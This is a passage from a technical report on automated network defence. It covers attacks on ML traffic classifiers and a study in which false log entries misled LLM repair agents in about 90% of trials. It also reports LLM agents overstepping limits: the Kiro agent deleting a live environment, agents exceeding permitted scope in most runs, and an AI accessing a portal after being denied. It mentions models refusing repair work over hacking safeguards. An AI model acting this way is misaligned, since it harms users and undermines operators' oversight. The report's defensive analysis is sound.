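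If the controller moves half the excess traffic, the links soon balance. If it moves all of the excess, the links balance after one minute, but the controller is still using the old measurement and moves another 20 Gbps. Traffic then swings back and forth every six minutes. If the controller moves 120% of the excess, the swings grow, and by the eighth minute link B would have to carry 111 Gbps, more than its capacity, even though the two links together have 80 Gbps to spare.

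The longer the delay, the smaller the controller's corrections have to be. If measurements are *d* intervals old, the imbalance dies away only when *a* is below 2 sin(π/(4*d* + 2)). The limit is 100% for a delay of one interval, 62% for two and 28% for five. A controller that works well in a laboratory, where measurements arrive immediately, can therefore become unstable on a live network without any change to its software.

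Engineers faced this problem long before they used machine learning in networks. *The Revised ARPANET Routing Metric* (Khanna and Zinky, 1989) describes how routers on the ARPANET, the internet's predecessor, chose paths by measured delay. Under heavy load, many routers moved traffic off a congested link at the same time, then moved it back together when the link looked empty. The revised method limited how much a link's metric, the value routers used to compare paths, could change between updates.

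### Controllers that share a radio cell

Two controllers that each move 60% of an imbalance can together move 120% of it, a setting no engineer would deliberately choose for a single controller. This is a particular concern in mobile networks, where an operator may run rApps from different suppliers on one controller, as Verizon plans to do.

The O-RAN Alliance, an industry group that writes specifications for these platforms, distinguishes three kinds of conflict. In a direct conflict, two applications try to change the same setting, such as a base station's transmission power, and the platform can detect this by comparing their requests. In an indirect conflict, the applications change different settings that affect the same thing. For instance, one tilts an antenna and the other changes the signal strength at which phones move to a neighbouring cell, and both changes shift the boundary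 between the cells. An implicit conflict is even less obvious because the applications share no setting. For example, an application that saves energy may switch off a lightly used cell that another application was keeping free for emergency traffic.

Suppose the tilt application and the handover application both try to balance the load between two cells. Each was trained separately and learned to remove 60% of the imbalance per interval, which is stable with a delay of one interval. Together they remove 120%, so growing numbers of phones move back and forth between the cells. Each application's log shows a sensible response to a real imbalance, so the fault isn't visible in either log.

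Brach del Prever, D'Oro and colleagues (2024) measured such conflicts in *PACIFISTA*. Their method runs each application alone in a test environment, records how it behaves and uses these profiles to estimate how badly a combination would conflict before an operator deploys it. In their experiments, users could lose 16% of their throughput even when the applications had similar goals. Applications with opposing goals could make the network unstable and reduce performance by up to 30%. These results come from experimental networks and do not show how often conflicts occur in commercial ones, but they suggest that an operator cannot avoid conflicts simply by choosing applications with similar goals.

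Testing every pair of applications soon becomes a lot of work. Ten applications form 45 pairs, and whenever a supplier retrains one of them, its behaviour may change and the operator has to repeat nine of the tests. Even then, testing in pairs may miss a problem. If three applications each remove 40% of an imbalance, any two remove 80% and pass the test, but all three together remove 120%.

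## Attacks aimed at the automated defence

The false positives, faulty files and oscillating controllers described so far harmed users by accident. An attacker can cause similar harm on purpose, because automated mitigation acts on traffic and measurements that outsiders partly control.

In the 1960s, telephone networks carried control tones on the same line as the conversation, and callers imitated the tones with a device called a blue box to make free long-distance calls. Telephone companies responded by moving the control signals to a separate channel. Meier, Holterbach and colleagues (2019), in *(Self) Driving Under the Influence*, point out that the internet has long had similar protection, because ordinary packets do not influence the control plane. A network that chooses routes according to the traffic it carries gives up part of this protection.

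### Aims and access

Meier and colleagues distinguish three levels of attacker access. A host attacker controls one or more machines that send or receive traffic. A man in the middle controls a link and can record, delay, drop or alter its traffic, but cannot break encryption. An attacker with operator access can reconfigure the network itself, perhaps after tricking an employee. The table matches these levels with five aims.

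| Aim | Least access needed | Part of the loop affected | Main defences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pass as legitimate | One host | Features and score | Robust training, longer observation |
| Get innocent users blocked | One host that can forge addresses or shares one | Score and choice of action | Source validation, limits on blocking by address |
| Shift the idea of normal traffic | Hosts that can send for weeks | Baseline or training data | Limits on how fast the baseline moves |
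| Exhaust the defence | Usually many hosts | Memory and rule tables | Grouped rules, limits on stored records |
| Corrupt measurements or outputs | One host for some systems, operator access for others | Telemetry or distribution | Independent measurements, authentication |

The research discussed here mainly used recorded traffic, simulated networks and test applications. It shows what an attacker could do to a particular system, but not how often attackers succeed against operators in practice. The fast-changing campaign that Nokia described is evidence from live traffic that attackers watch how a defence reacts, but it does not show that they have fooled a learned model.

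### Hostile traffic that passes as legitimate

In an evasion attack, the attacker alters hostile traffic until the classifier labels it benign, deliberately causing a false negative. The attacker needs only a host to send the traffic from, but knowing more about the classifier makes the attack easier.

*Robustifying ML-powered Network Classifiers with PANTS* (Jin and Apostolaki, 2025) studied the most favourable case for the attacker, who knows everything about the model. One example is a classifier that recognises real-time applications, such as games, so that the operator can send them over a fast path with little capacity. The paper's software, PANTS, changed traffic at the sending machine and fooled three neural networks in 81.12%, 94.25% and 99.80% of attempts. The median success rate across the whole evaluation was 35.31%, so the result depends heavily on the classifier and on what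 the attacker is allowed to change.

An application developer could use this method to get faster service than competitors. Jin and Apostolaki also describe a more damaging possibility, in which a compromised router disguises ordinary traffic as real-time traffic. The fast path then fills up, and genuine games and calls slow down or fail. They did not measure this congestion, but the scenario shows how fooling a classifier can harm people whose traffic it classified correctly.

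Attackers who know nothing about the operator's model can train a substitute on public data, find traffic that fools it, and hope the same traffic fools the real one. *Controllability-Aware Adversarial Examples Against LLM-Based Network Traffic Classifiers* (Li, 2026) tested this approach on seven large language models that received traffic measurements as text, using more than 500,000 altered examples generated from five datasets. On one dataset, the language models were 7.2 times as vulnerable as LightGBM, a conventional classifier built from decision trees, but on another, LightGBM was 1.43 times as vulnerable as the language models. An operator therefore can't assume that a language model will be harder or easier to fool than the older classifier it replaces.

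Most of this research is about intrusions or identifying applications. A DDoS flood is harder to disguise because its volume does the damage. The attacker in the online shop example could vary the size and timing of packets, but would still have to send more than 500 Mbps to fill the shop's line, and a simple counter would register that. Disguise helps more when each request makes the server do a lot of work, because a modest number of ordinary-looking requests can then overload it. *CPAD* (Koungni, Siracusa and Doriguzzi-Corin, 2025) tested altered attacks, including DDoS traffic, and reports that they evaded a deep-learning detector while staying within limits meant to keep them realistic.

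### Attacks that exist only as numbers

Many studies report high success rates for attacks that nobody could send over a network. The classifier usually receives a row of features that summarise a connection, and the researchers' software alters those numbers directly. For example, a connection with 10 packets and 6,000 bytes has a mean packet size of 600 bytes. If the software changes only the mean, lowering it to 450, the altered features may fool the classifier, but no real connection could have those values.

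Let φ be the program that turns a sequence of packets *p* into features *x* = φ(*p*), and let *f* be the classifier. An attack on the features needs an *x*′ close to *x* for which *f*(*x*′) ≠ *f*(*x*). A real attacker needs a sequence of packets *p*′ for which *f*(φ(*p*′)) ≠ *f*(φ(*p*)), and φ usually can't be inverted to find one. Even if a suitable sequence exists, it may require something outside the attacker's control, such as a shorter reply from the victim's server, or it may defeat the sender's purpose. In an example from Jin and Apostolaki, an internet call passes for web browsing once the sender delays enough packets, but the delays make conversation impossible.

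Li counted how many features a sender controls directly. The share ranged from 14 of 25 in one dataset to 25 of 82 in another. The other features depend on the other end of the connection, the network path, or behaviour over many connections. Li's attacks did not change these, which makes them more realistic than most. However, the attacks could still produce fractional packet counts, and Li did not check whether the altered traffic would still do harm.

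In *Constrained Network Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Grini, Taheri and colleagues measured how much such impossibilities matter. They ran seven standard attack algorithms on NSL-KDD, an old benchmark, and discarded every altered record that broke basic rules, such as one that combined a protocol with a service that never uses it. Up to 80.3% of the altered records were invalid. Without them, the severity of most attacks fell by between 52.49% and 99.84%. Some of the remaining records may also be impossible, because the filter checked them for consistency but did not test whether packets could be built from them.

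Other studies' results should not be discounted by the same proportion, which would cut a reported success rate of 90% to about 18%, because Grini and colleagues discarded the invalid records, whereas a determined attacker would try to repair them. *Adversarial Robustness Is Not Zero-Day Generalization* comes closer to such repairs by enforcing eight rules that keep calculated features consistent with the values they are calculated from. This removes the most obvious inconsistencies, but the paper acknowledges that even the corrected flows might not correspond to any real sequence of packets.

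*Out of Sync, Out of Sight* (2026) concludes from earlier theoretical work that success rates measured on features systematically overstate what attackers can achieve with real traffic. The size of the error is less clear. Researchers know about the problem but often leave it unsolved. For example, none of the five attacks in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks* (2026) accounts for whether the altered features are valid, which the paper lists as a limitation.

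But attacks built from packets can also work very well. *A Hard-Label Black-Box Evasion Attack against ML-based Malicious Traffic Detection Systems* (2025) describes software that alters the traffic itself and receives only the detector's decision to accept or reject each attempt. The software's average success rate against six detectors was more than 96%. An operator should therefore distrust a success rate computed on features, without assuming that the detector is safe.

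### Longer observation and robust training

A classifier that decides early gives the attacker less to disguise. *NetGuise* (2026) tests a method for hiding traffic from a censor that classifies each connection by its first 30 packets. On the stricter of two measures, the method evaded the classifier 82.4% of the time. Evasion fell to 43.6% when the classifier examined 50 packets and to 26.1% when it examined 100. But the method still changed only the first 30 packets, and an attacker who knew about the longer window could disguise more. A DDoS filter that waits for more packets also lets more of the attack through before it acts.

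Robust training, also called adversarial training, adds correctly labelled examples of disguised hostile traffic to the training data. Jin and Apostolaki found that the standard version makes a traffic classifier less accurate on ordinary traffic, partly because the model learns from inputs that could never occur. They instead trained on altered traffic that a real sender could produce. This made the classifiers 52.7% more robust without lowering their accuracy, and also helped against attackers with abilities the training had not covered.

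This is good evidence for training on realistic examples, but 52.7% is still far from full protection. An operator needs to check the false-positive rate separately, because a small change in it can affect many people. For the provider in the earlier example, with 9.99 million legitimate addresses, a rise of 0.1 percentage points would block another 9,990 of them every day.

Some defences guarantee that small changes to a classifier's input features will not change its decision. The paper on packet-based evasion reports that its method often gets around this protection, because inserting a few packets can change the features a lot. It suggests guarantees that cover up to a set number of inserted packets, which would better match what an attacker can do.

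### Getting the defence to block innocent users

The sender of a packet sets its source address, and the network may not check it. If a filter blocks traffic by source address, an attacker can get an innocent user blocked by forging packets from that user's address, and doesn't need to receive any replies. Conventional and learned filters share this weakness, because even a classifier that correctly recognises the packets as hostile may block the wrong person.

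The direct remedy for forged source addresses is source validation, in which an internet provider discards packets from a customer if the source address does not belong to that customer. This stops forgery close to the sender. But a network under attack cannot install validation on the attacker's network, and a provider that installs it mainly protects other providers' customers. Attackers can keep forging addresses as long as a few networks lack validation.

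The receiving network can check for forged source addresses itself when traffic uses TCP. A TCP connection begins with an exchange in which the server sends a number to the claimed address and expects a matching reply. A forger elsewhere on the internet normally never sees the number. A filter that blocks an address only for traffic sent after this exchange is therefore hard to trick with forged packets, but it doesn't block the many floods that never complete the exchange.

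Source validation on the attacker's network would have stopped the forged queries behind the DNS flood against the shop. But the replies reached the shop from genuine DNS servers, and a provider that blocked those servers' addresses across its whole network would also cut its other customers off from them.

Source validation also doesn't help when an infected phone shares a public address with 499 other subscribers, because the traffic does come from that address. In this case, the operator has to limit the effects of a block.

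One way to limit the damage from forged traffic is to make blocks expire quickly. If five seconds of forged traffic triggers a ten-minute block, each second of it causes two minutes of disruption. A one-minute block reduces that to 12 seconds, but it also lets a real attacker return after a minute. Many systems respond to repeat attacks with longer blocks, which restores the forger's advantage.

An operator can also cap the number of addresses that software may block without approval. A cap of 10,000 would prevent a forger from disconnecting a whole country, but it would also let the software block only 0.25% of the four million addresses in the earlier botnet example. Once the software reaches the cap, it makes more sense for it to switch to a different response, such as a challenge or a rule based on ports and packet sizes, than to stop adding blocks. An exempt list for emergency services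 and major DNS servers would help too, although forgers could then use the exempt addresses to get through.

### Shifting the idea of normal traffic

A learned baseline follows recent traffic, so anyone who can send traffic for long enough can influence it. If traffic rises permanently, the simple baseline from the first section closes a fixed share of the remaining gap to the new level after every window. It eventually reaches that level, whether the extra traffic comes from customers or from an attacker. Researchers call this kind of deliberate interference poisoning.

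An operator can slow this down by limiting how fast the baseline may rise. With a limit of 10% a week, the shop's baseline of 6,250 packets a second would take just over seven weeks to double and about 30 weeks to reach the 106,250 that arrived during the DNS flood. The attacker would have to keep paying for the extra traffic, and staff would have many chances to notice it. But a shop whose sales grew by 20% a week would also exceed the limit, and its filter would become steadily more likely to flag real customers until someone approved a higher baseline. A fixed limit based on the capacity of the shop's line is a useful backstop because past traffic doesn't affect it.

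Classifiers trained on an older detector's labels learn to accept whatever attackers got past that detector. Robust training does not fix this, because it relies on correct labels. Staff can compare each retrained model with its predecessor on a set of hand-checked examples, though a small set will miss a change that affects only one kind of attack.

More direct poisoning usually requires more access. *When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, 2025) describes two earlier lines of research on network defences that learn by trial and error. In both, an attacker who had already broken into part of the system misled the defence by tampering with its telemetry. These results are better evidence of how an intruder could stay hidden than of what an outsider could do.

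### Exhausting the defence

A defence needs memory and processing power, and an attacker can try to use them up. Meier and colleagues note that programmable switches have little memory, so an application that stores a record for every connection is easier to overwhelm on a switch than on an ordinary server. Some monitoring programs save memory with compact data structures sized for average traffic. An attacker can make the programs' statistics inaccurate by filling these structures with chosen traffic. Meier and colleagues reasoned from the designs of these systems and did not attack them.

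Filtering rules are another scarce resource. Blocking each address in the earlier example's botnet separately would take four million rules, far more than a router's forwarding hardware can hold. Grouping the addresses into prefixes saves space, but a rule for one /24 blocks 256 addresses, and some of their users may be innocent. An attacker who fills the rule table can therefore push the operator towards broader blocking. Rules that match characteristics of the traffic instead of individual addresses are often a better choice. For example, a single rule against packets from port 53 stopped the flood against the shop, regardless of how many servers sent it.

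Operators also need to decide in advance whether a filter should fail open or closed when its memory runs out.

### False measurements

Meier and colleagues ran their most detailed experiment on Blink, a research system that reroutes traffic within the data plane when a path fails. Blink follows fixed rules and uses no machine learning. For each destination prefix, it monitors a sample of connections, for example 64, and counts how many are resending packets, which suggests packet loss. If half of the sampled connections are resending, Blink moves the prefix to another path.

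Any host can resend packets without having lost any. The obstacle for an attacker is getting enough connections into the sample. Blink replaces a connection that ends or goes quiet, but hostile connections can stay active and keep their places. If a share *q* of connections is hostile and a legitimate one stays in the sample for an average time *t*_R, the probability that a hostile connection occupies a given place after time *t* is

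1 − (1 − *q*)^(*t*/*t*_R).

Meier and colleagues used *q* = 5.25% and *t*_R = 8.37 seconds, a value taken from recorded internet traffic. They report that hostile connections filled half the sample after 172 seconds on average, although the formula as printed gives about 108 seconds. Both times are well under the 8.5 minutes after which Blink starts a new sample. Fifty simulations with 2,000 legitimate and 105 hostile connections gave similar results. After about 200 seconds, an attacker could usually have triggered a false reroute, possibly onto a path under the attacker's control. The researchers consider 5% of the traffic to a popular destination substantial but within reach of a small botnet.

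Pytheas adjusts video streaming for groups of similar viewers according to the quality that their devices report. A few devices that falsely report poor quality could lower the resolution for the whole group. A man-in-the-middle attacker could have a larger effect by slowing one data centre's traffic until entire groups switch to another and overload it.

The natural defence is to compare a suspicious measurement with an independent one. Blink could check whether the timing of resent packets fits the round-trip times of many legitimate connections, which an outsider would find hard to learn. It could also send test packets along the supposedly broken path, but waiting for the answers would slow it down, and its designers built it for speed. Pytheas could look at the spread of reports within a group and separately treat a minority that reports poor quality. Meier and colleagues proposed these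 measures without testing them, and warned that it is difficult to be sure two measurements are independent. For example, two routers that sample the same forged traffic will produce matching measurements.

Authenticating a report with a digital signature can prove that it came from a particular router and that nobody changed it on the way, but not that the traffic the router counted was genuine.

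### Misleading text in logs

Telemetry includes text, some of it written by outsiders. *Agentic Cloud Decoys* (2026) points out that cloud providers record verbatim the names and request details that a sender chooses. This did little harm while only engineers and simple programs read the logs, but a language model may treat the same text as evidence about what went wrong, or even as advice.

Pasquini and colleagues tested this on software agents that diagnose faults and propose repairs (the next section explains how such agents work). The attacker had no special access and knew only what the system's public interface revealed. The attacker caused errors that the application logged, and used them to place a false explanation and a harmful remedy in the telemetry. The researchers used two agent designs, two OpenAI models (GPT-4o and GPT-4.1), three test applications and three harmful goals,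 and ran each of the 36 combinations five times.

The attack succeeded in 90% of the 180 trials on average. A trial counted as a success if the agent's proposed repair matched the attacker's goal, so the figure does not show how many of these proposals an engineer would have approved. Another language model judged whether they matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The success rate was lowest, at 82%, on a hotel booking application that recorded little text from outsiders. The attack succeeded somewhat less often against GPT-4.1 than against GPT-4o. Both models are old by late-2026 standards, and the applications were small online services, so the rate for a current agent in a telecom network could be quite different.

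Ordinary prompt injection, where the inserted text openly orders the model to do something, failed every time in a comparison test, and the agents often identified it as an attack. The false explanations worked because they resembled what the agents were looking for. They also got past several commercial and academic detectors designed to catch injected commands.

The researchers' defence replaces text from outsiders with neutral labels before the agent reads it. The same text always gets the same label, so the agent can still detect, for example, that one user caused many of the errors. When the researchers repeated the attacks with this defence, none succeeded. This is strong evidence that the defence works against the original attack, but they did not test attackers who had adapted to it. The defence also depends on finding every log field that an outsider can influence, which is harder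 in a national network with equipment from many suppliers than in a test application.

Removing the inserted text leaves the errors that the attack generated in the measurements. In 42.9% of the trials with ordinary prompt injection, the agent ignored the inserted text and proposed an unrelated repair, usually for those errors. An operator therefore needs independent measurements as well as clean text. The survey *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (Bilal, Crowcroft and colleagues, 2026) lists compromised operational evidence among the threats to such agents.

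### Radio controllers and their outputs

An attacker who can change a model's outputs does not need to fool the model. In a mobile network, the model's decision travels from an application through the radio controller to the base stations. If an attacker alters it on the way, a base station may shut down a busy cell even though the model correctly recommended keeping it on, and tests of the model's accuracy would not detect the change.

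Farooq and Zhu (2026), in *Cyber Resilience in Next-Generation Networks*, trace this risk to the way Open RAN divides a base station into units that may come from different suppliers. An attacker between two units could alter control messages or replay old ones, and a rogue radio unit could send false signals. They also warn that a vulnerable rApp or xApp (a faster-acting application) could spread faulty policies through the whole radio network. Their survey does not estimate how likely these threats are.

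According to Farooq and Zhu, security frameworks for the controllers are at an early stage, and the O-RAN Alliance is still defining how a platform should establish trust in an application and which policies should govern its installation. Such checks could keep out applications from unknown sources, and authentication could prevent messages from being altered between the controller and the base station. Neither would stop a trusted application from acting on false measurements. A base station could refuse dangerous settings whatever their source, for example by keeping at least one cell on in every area, but an attacker could still do damage with settings inside the permitted range.

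## Language-model agents that diagnose and repair networks

The software agents that Pasquini and colleagues misled with false log entries use a large language model, a system trained on vast amounts of text, to choose each step. A traffic classifier only converts a fixed set of features into a score, but an agent can look through alarms, search logs, read a manual or run a test on a router, and each result affects what it does next. The agent then writes a diagnosis and proposes a repair or, if it has permission, carries one out.

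Bilal and colleagues define an agent's authority by the tools it can use to read information or make changes, and the checks it cannot bypass. At the lowest level of authority, an agent only retrieves and summarises information. Further up, it drafts a configuration change that someone else applies, and at the highest level it makes changes and verifies the results by itself. Their review of research up to August 2026 found fairly strong evidence that agents can help with reading and diagnosis. The evidence becomes much less complete as agents get closer to changing a live system.

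### One incident, from alarm to verified repair

Suppose 800 broadband customers in the south of a city lose service at 02:10 because the routing program on a router called south-edge-2 has stopped. An agent receives the alarm and a helpdesk ticket that wrongly lists a switch closer to the customers as the cause.

The agent first gathers evidence. The fault has also stopped the router's telemetry, so the dashboard still shows a healthy reading from 02:09. If the agent doesn't check when the last measurement arrived, it will rule out the faulty router.

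The logs then point to a plausible but false cause. An engineer changed the switch's settings at 01:30, and the ticket attributes the fault to the same switch. One more query would disprove this by showing that customers on two other switches are also offline. Agents often leave such gaps in their evidence. *Incident-Arena* (Fu, Drabla and colleagues, 2026) cites the Cloud-OpsBench benchmark, which measured 76% accuracy in naming the cause of a fault, but only 38% on a measure of whether the evidence supported the diagnosis. A correct guess still fixes the fault, but engineers reviewing poorly supported diagnoses will struggle to tell which are correct.

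Suppose the agent does find the stopped program. It has to restart the program on south-edge-2, but the city also has a healthy router called north-edge-2. If the agent sends the command there by mistake, the router will accept it because the command is valid, and customers in the north will lose service while the router relearns its routes. In R2Act, another study that Fu and colleagues cite, 39.5–62.0% of correctly diagnosed incidents still received an invalid recovery action.

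If the agent restarts the right program, the router reports success, which only means that the program has started. A faulty setting could stop it again ten minutes later. The agent needs to test the connection from the customers' side, wait, test it again and confirm that nothing else has changed. If it closes the ticket too early, the customers may go offline again with nobody working on the fault.

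Small error rates add up over a long repair. Agents in *Incident-Arena* took 68 steps per trial on average. If each step carried an independent 1% chance of a mistake that ruined the repair, about half of the repairs would succeed (0.99⁶⁸ ≈ 0.50). Real agents notice and correct some of their mistakes, so this is only an illustration.

### How often agents complete a repair

Fu and colleagues ran one of the strictest tests of complete repairs. They built 20 tasks around working copies of an online shop, a business management system and a chat service. Agents had an hour and limited permissions. After each repair, software measured the service under fresh traffic for three minutes, restarted the affected part or triggered the fault again, and checked that the agent had stayed within its permitted scope. Agents could not pass by emptying a queue or switching off traffic to silence an alarm.

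The researchers ran 3,000 trials of ten configurations, with models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Meta and Zhipu. The best configuration passed 64.3% of its trials. Its failures included incomplete repairs and agents that ran out of time, so the 35.7% failure rate is not a rate of harm. Models occasionally refused to continue because of their safeguards against hacking. An operator would need a backup in case this happened during an outage.

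Agents did worse when faults overlapped. *SRE-Marathon* (Tian, Bai and colleagues, 2026) introduced about 60 faults in an hour, with around six active at a time. The agent could work for up to 110 seconds in every two minutes, and each fault lasted four to twelve minutes. For each fault, an agent earned a third of the points for linking it to the right alarms, a third for locating the cause and a third for repairing it in time. Any attempt at a forbidden operation halved the total score.

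The best of ten methods scored 41.3 out of 100, below the 66.7 that an agent would have scored by locating every cause but repairing nothing. Agents often linked and located faults but almost never finished a repair while the fault was active. The schedule was deliberately harsher than a normal hour of operations, so the score mainly reflects how agents perform in a crisis.

Earlier results were better. *SREGym*, published by Tian and colleagues in May 2026, reports that the best agents diagnosed 72.6% of its 90 problems and fixed 78.5%. Results differed by up to 40% between kinds of failure. Newer benchmarks use different tasks and impose stricter conditions, so their lower scores do not mean that agents have become worse.

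These three benchmarks test cloud applications, and fewer tests cover telecom equipment. *CTBench* (2026) tests whether agents can locate faults in a network with equipment from several vendors. OperAID checks repairs on a live 5G core, but it has only three tasks, according to Fu and colleagues.

### Agents that find faults in healthy networks

Most benchmarks give an agent a real fault to find, but a NOC also receives complaints about networks that are working properly. *FaulT-Bench* (Tseng, Bogahawatta et al., 2026) tested three agents on 200 scenarios in eight emulated networks, which ran real routing software on virtual devices. Claude Code and SADE used Claude Sonnet 4.6, and ReAct used GPT-5. Stronger models have since replaced both.

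The agents' average score was 0.93 out of 1 when a ticket accurately described a real fault, 0.96 when it named the wrong device, and 0.91 when it gave the wrong cause. The ticket in the example above, which attributed the fault to the switch, therefore probably would not have misled them, because a real fault produces symptoms that an agent can observe directly.

In 72 of the scenarios, the network was healthy and the ticket was wrong. The researchers also rewrote these tickets in different styles. The table shows how often each agent reported a fault anyway, as a share of the runs in which it answered.

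| Ticket about a healthy network | SADE | Claude Code | ReAct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical, suspects a cause | 24% | 11% | 16% |
| Non-technical, certain of the cause | 20% | 7% | 20% |
| Non-technical, vague | 32% | 20% | 39% |
| Non-technical, unsure, no addresses or device names | 34% | 74% | 45% |

The agents usually disproved the reported symptom but then kept searching until they found a harmless oddity to blame. A ticket that confidently made a false claim did little damage because the agent could test the claim, but a vague ticket gave it much less to test. With the least detailed tickets, Claude Code also failed to reach any conclusion in 49% of its runs.

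SADE follows the step-by-step procedures that network engineers use. In an earlier test on 523 incidents, its F1 score for identifying causes was 37 percentage points higher than a GPT-5 agent's (Tseng, Bogahawatta and colleagues, *SADE*, 2026). On healthy networks, however, it raised more false alarms than Claude Code, which used the same model without these procedures. The researchers suggest that the procedures gave SADE more ways to find an apparent fault.

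Newer models did not solve the problem. *Let AI Agents Translate Networks, Not Reason About Them* (Hè and Apostolaki, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Opus 4.8 on 96 incidents and 40 healthy cases in a much larger emulated network. Without extra tools, GPT-5.6 Sol located faults with an F1 score of 0.672, and both models reported a fault in almost every healthy case. A larger network contains more harmless oddities, which may explain the higher false-alarm rate, but the researchers did not test this.

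False alarms matter most when an agent monitors a network continuously, because most of the sites it checks will be healthy. The average false-alarm rate for technical tickets in *FaulT-Bench* was 17%. At that rate, an agent that checked 1,000 healthy sites every night would produce 170 false reports a night. If it could also make repairs, it might change 170 working sites.

### Completed tasks with harmful side effects

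An agent can complete its task and still damage something else. In *VeriHarm-Bench* (2026), coding agents completed about 95% of their tasks on average, but only 37.0% without causing unintended harm. Operators should therefore not judge an agent by completed tickets alone. The benchmark covers programming and was designed to expose this kind of failure, so its results do not show how often a network agent would cause harm in routine work.

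Fu and colleagues cite two studies of work closer to network operations. In one, agents with incomplete instructions for managing software systems went beyond what they were allowed to do in 55.8–67.8% of runs. In the other, human administrators safely repaired 93.4% of database faults, while the best automated method repaired 17.9%. Both results depend on the models and permissions tested. The database study is especially useful because it includes a human comparison, which most benchmarks lack. Without one, an operator can't tell whether an agent that passes 64% of its trials is worse than the engineers who would otherwise do the work.

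### What operators allow in practice

Large internet companies already use language models to investigate faults in their own systems. Tseng and colleagues list a system at ByteDance that diagnoses faults through dialogue, several at Alibaba that locate faults and find their causes, and one at Meta in which several agents handle network events. These systems are in live use, but that does not show how much authority the agents have to change anything.

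Telecom operators have announced more diagnosis and repair tools than they have put into live use. As part of its nationwide rollout of Ericsson's controller, Verizon plans to test and deploy rApps that detect anomalies in radio cells, explain their causes and optimise the network, according to TelecomTV. The announcement does not say whether these applications use language models.

Telstra's proof of concept had two phases. In the first, a language model combined data from several vendors' equipment for engineers to use. In the second, an agent performed the automatic recovery described in the first section, also consulting Telstra's knowledge database. Red Hat illustrates the benefit with an imagined case in which a business owner's live broadcast continues almost undisturbed while the agent works around a failed server. The trial is not evidence that the system is in routine use.

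### The AWS disruption of December 2025

In February 2026, the Financial Times reported that an AI agent had caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS), Amazon's cloud business. According to The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*, the newspaper cited four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers had allowed Kiro, Amazon's AI coding tool, to make changes in mid-December. Kiro decided to delete and rebuild an environment, which interrupted a customer-facing system for 13 hours.

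The newspaper also reported that AWS gave such tools the same permissions as the engineers who used them. A second person would normally have had to approve the changes, but nobody did. A senior employee called the outages "small but entirely foreseeable" and said engineers had let the agent work without intervening.

Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the disruption affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking cloud spending, in one of its 39 regions, and that no customers had contacted it about the problem. GeekWire notes that the region was in mainland China. Amazon also said that the engineer had broader permissions than expected and that Kiro asks for authorisation by default. It has since required peer review for access to live systems.

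The Financial Times also linked a second incident to another Amazon tool, Q Developer. Amazon called the claim that a second event had affected AWS "entirely false". A spokesperson later told GeekWire that the event had happened elsewhere in Amazon.

The two accounts of the December disruption are largely compatible. Amazon explains why the deletion was possible, while the newspaper's sources describe how the agent chose to delete the environment. Amazon's public reply does not deny that Kiro did so. The company is right that an engineer with the same permissions could have done the same damage, but an engineer might have chosen a smaller repair. Amazon has not published its internal review, which might settle this.

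Unlike the outages in earlier sections, this one reportedly began when a language-model agent made a harmful change. It is therefore direct evidence about the risks of giving agents authority, though it involved a cloud service for tracking costs and not a network. One incident can't show whether agents make such mistakes more often than engineers. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that they do, but a fair comparison would need the number of similar changes each has made.

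In a separate case at Amazon's retail business, a person carried out the change, but by the company's account this did not prevent a mistake. Amazon said an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The company maintained that the underlying cause was unrelated to AI, because its systems had let a user error spread too far. Fortune (2026) reports that internal documents originally listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, and that someone removed the reference to AI before a meeting.

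### How much autonomy to allow

Supporters of wider autonomy point first to speed. Red Hat says engineers often spend hours finding the cause of a fault. Each run in *FaulT-Bench* took about six minutes and cost roughly 28 cents, or about $165 for a full pass. Agents might also prevent some manual mistakes. Tian and colleagues cite a study of a large cloud service in which faulty code and configuration caused 39.5% of serious incidents. In 2021, a single BGP configuration error, a conventional failure, disrupted Meta's services worldwide for six hours. But agents that change configurations can make such errors too, so autonomy helps only if they make fewer than the people they replace.

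A simple calculation shows when speed is worth the risk. Let *H* be the time an engineer needs to repair a fault alone and *t* the time an agent needs. The agent succeeds with probability *s*. With probability *h*, it makes the outage worse and adds a delay *D*. If an engineer takes over whenever the agent fails, the expected length of the outage is

*t* + (1 − *s*)*H* + *hD*.

Suppose the engineer needs two hours and the agent needs ten minutes, and the agent succeeds 64% of the time and does harm 10% of the time. The success rate is about the best in *Incident-Arena*, and the other values are invented. The expected outage is then about 53 minutes plus a tenth of *D*, the time a harmful mistake adds. The agent therefore does better than the engineer working alone unless *D* is more than about 11 hours, which is shorter than the 13-hour interruption that the Financial Times reported.

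If an engineer spends 15 minutes reviewing each proposed repair and stops four out of five harmful ones, the expected outage becomes about 68 minutes plus a fiftieth of *D*. Review is worthwhile if a harmful mistake would add more than about three hours. An operator could therefore reasonably let an agent restart a single program but require approval before it deletes an environment. The benefit of review depends on engineers catching harmful proposals, which the section on human oversight examines.

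Operators worry about accountability as well as accuracy. TelecomTV says a defining question for them is how much autonomy they can safely give an agent if they can't prove what it did, why it did it or whether it stayed within its limits. It mentions an AI system that accessed an Australian government portal after its first request was denied. False alarms are another concern, and Tseng and colleagues, citing work on systems at ByteDance and Alibaba, describe them as a dominant operational cost.

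Hè and Apostolaki oppose giving agents control of the whole process. They argue that a model's errors build up over long chains of reasoning, and that the data describing a very large network is more text than a model can process at once. In their system, TypoNet, a language model only translates the network's records into logical rules. Software tests each rule against evidence from the network, and a solver uses the rules to work out what would happen if, for example, a link failed. The rules agreed with 97.4% of the network behaviour held back for testing. Without the tests that reject bad rules, agreement fell to 41%.

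GPT-5.6 Sol's F1 score for locating faults rose from 0.672 to 0.757 when it could consult TypoNet. Without TypoNet, the models reported faults in almost every healthy case. With it, false alarms fell by a factor of two to three, which probably still left false alarms in at least a third of healthy cases. These results are preliminary and come from an emulated network. On a live network, the rules could become outdated within hours, and the solver's conclusions would then be correct only for an earlier state of the network.

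## Technical limits on automated action

Filters, recovery software and language-model agents will all make some wrong decisions, and better training only reduces the number, so operators also limit the harm one wrong decision can do. Conventional software enforces most of these limits by checking, delaying or reversing actions, and it works the same way whether a model or a fixed rule chose the action.

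### The blast radius of one decision

The blast radius of a faulty action is the share of users or equipment it can affect. Combined with the number of users and the duration, it gives a rough measure of harm in user-minutes:
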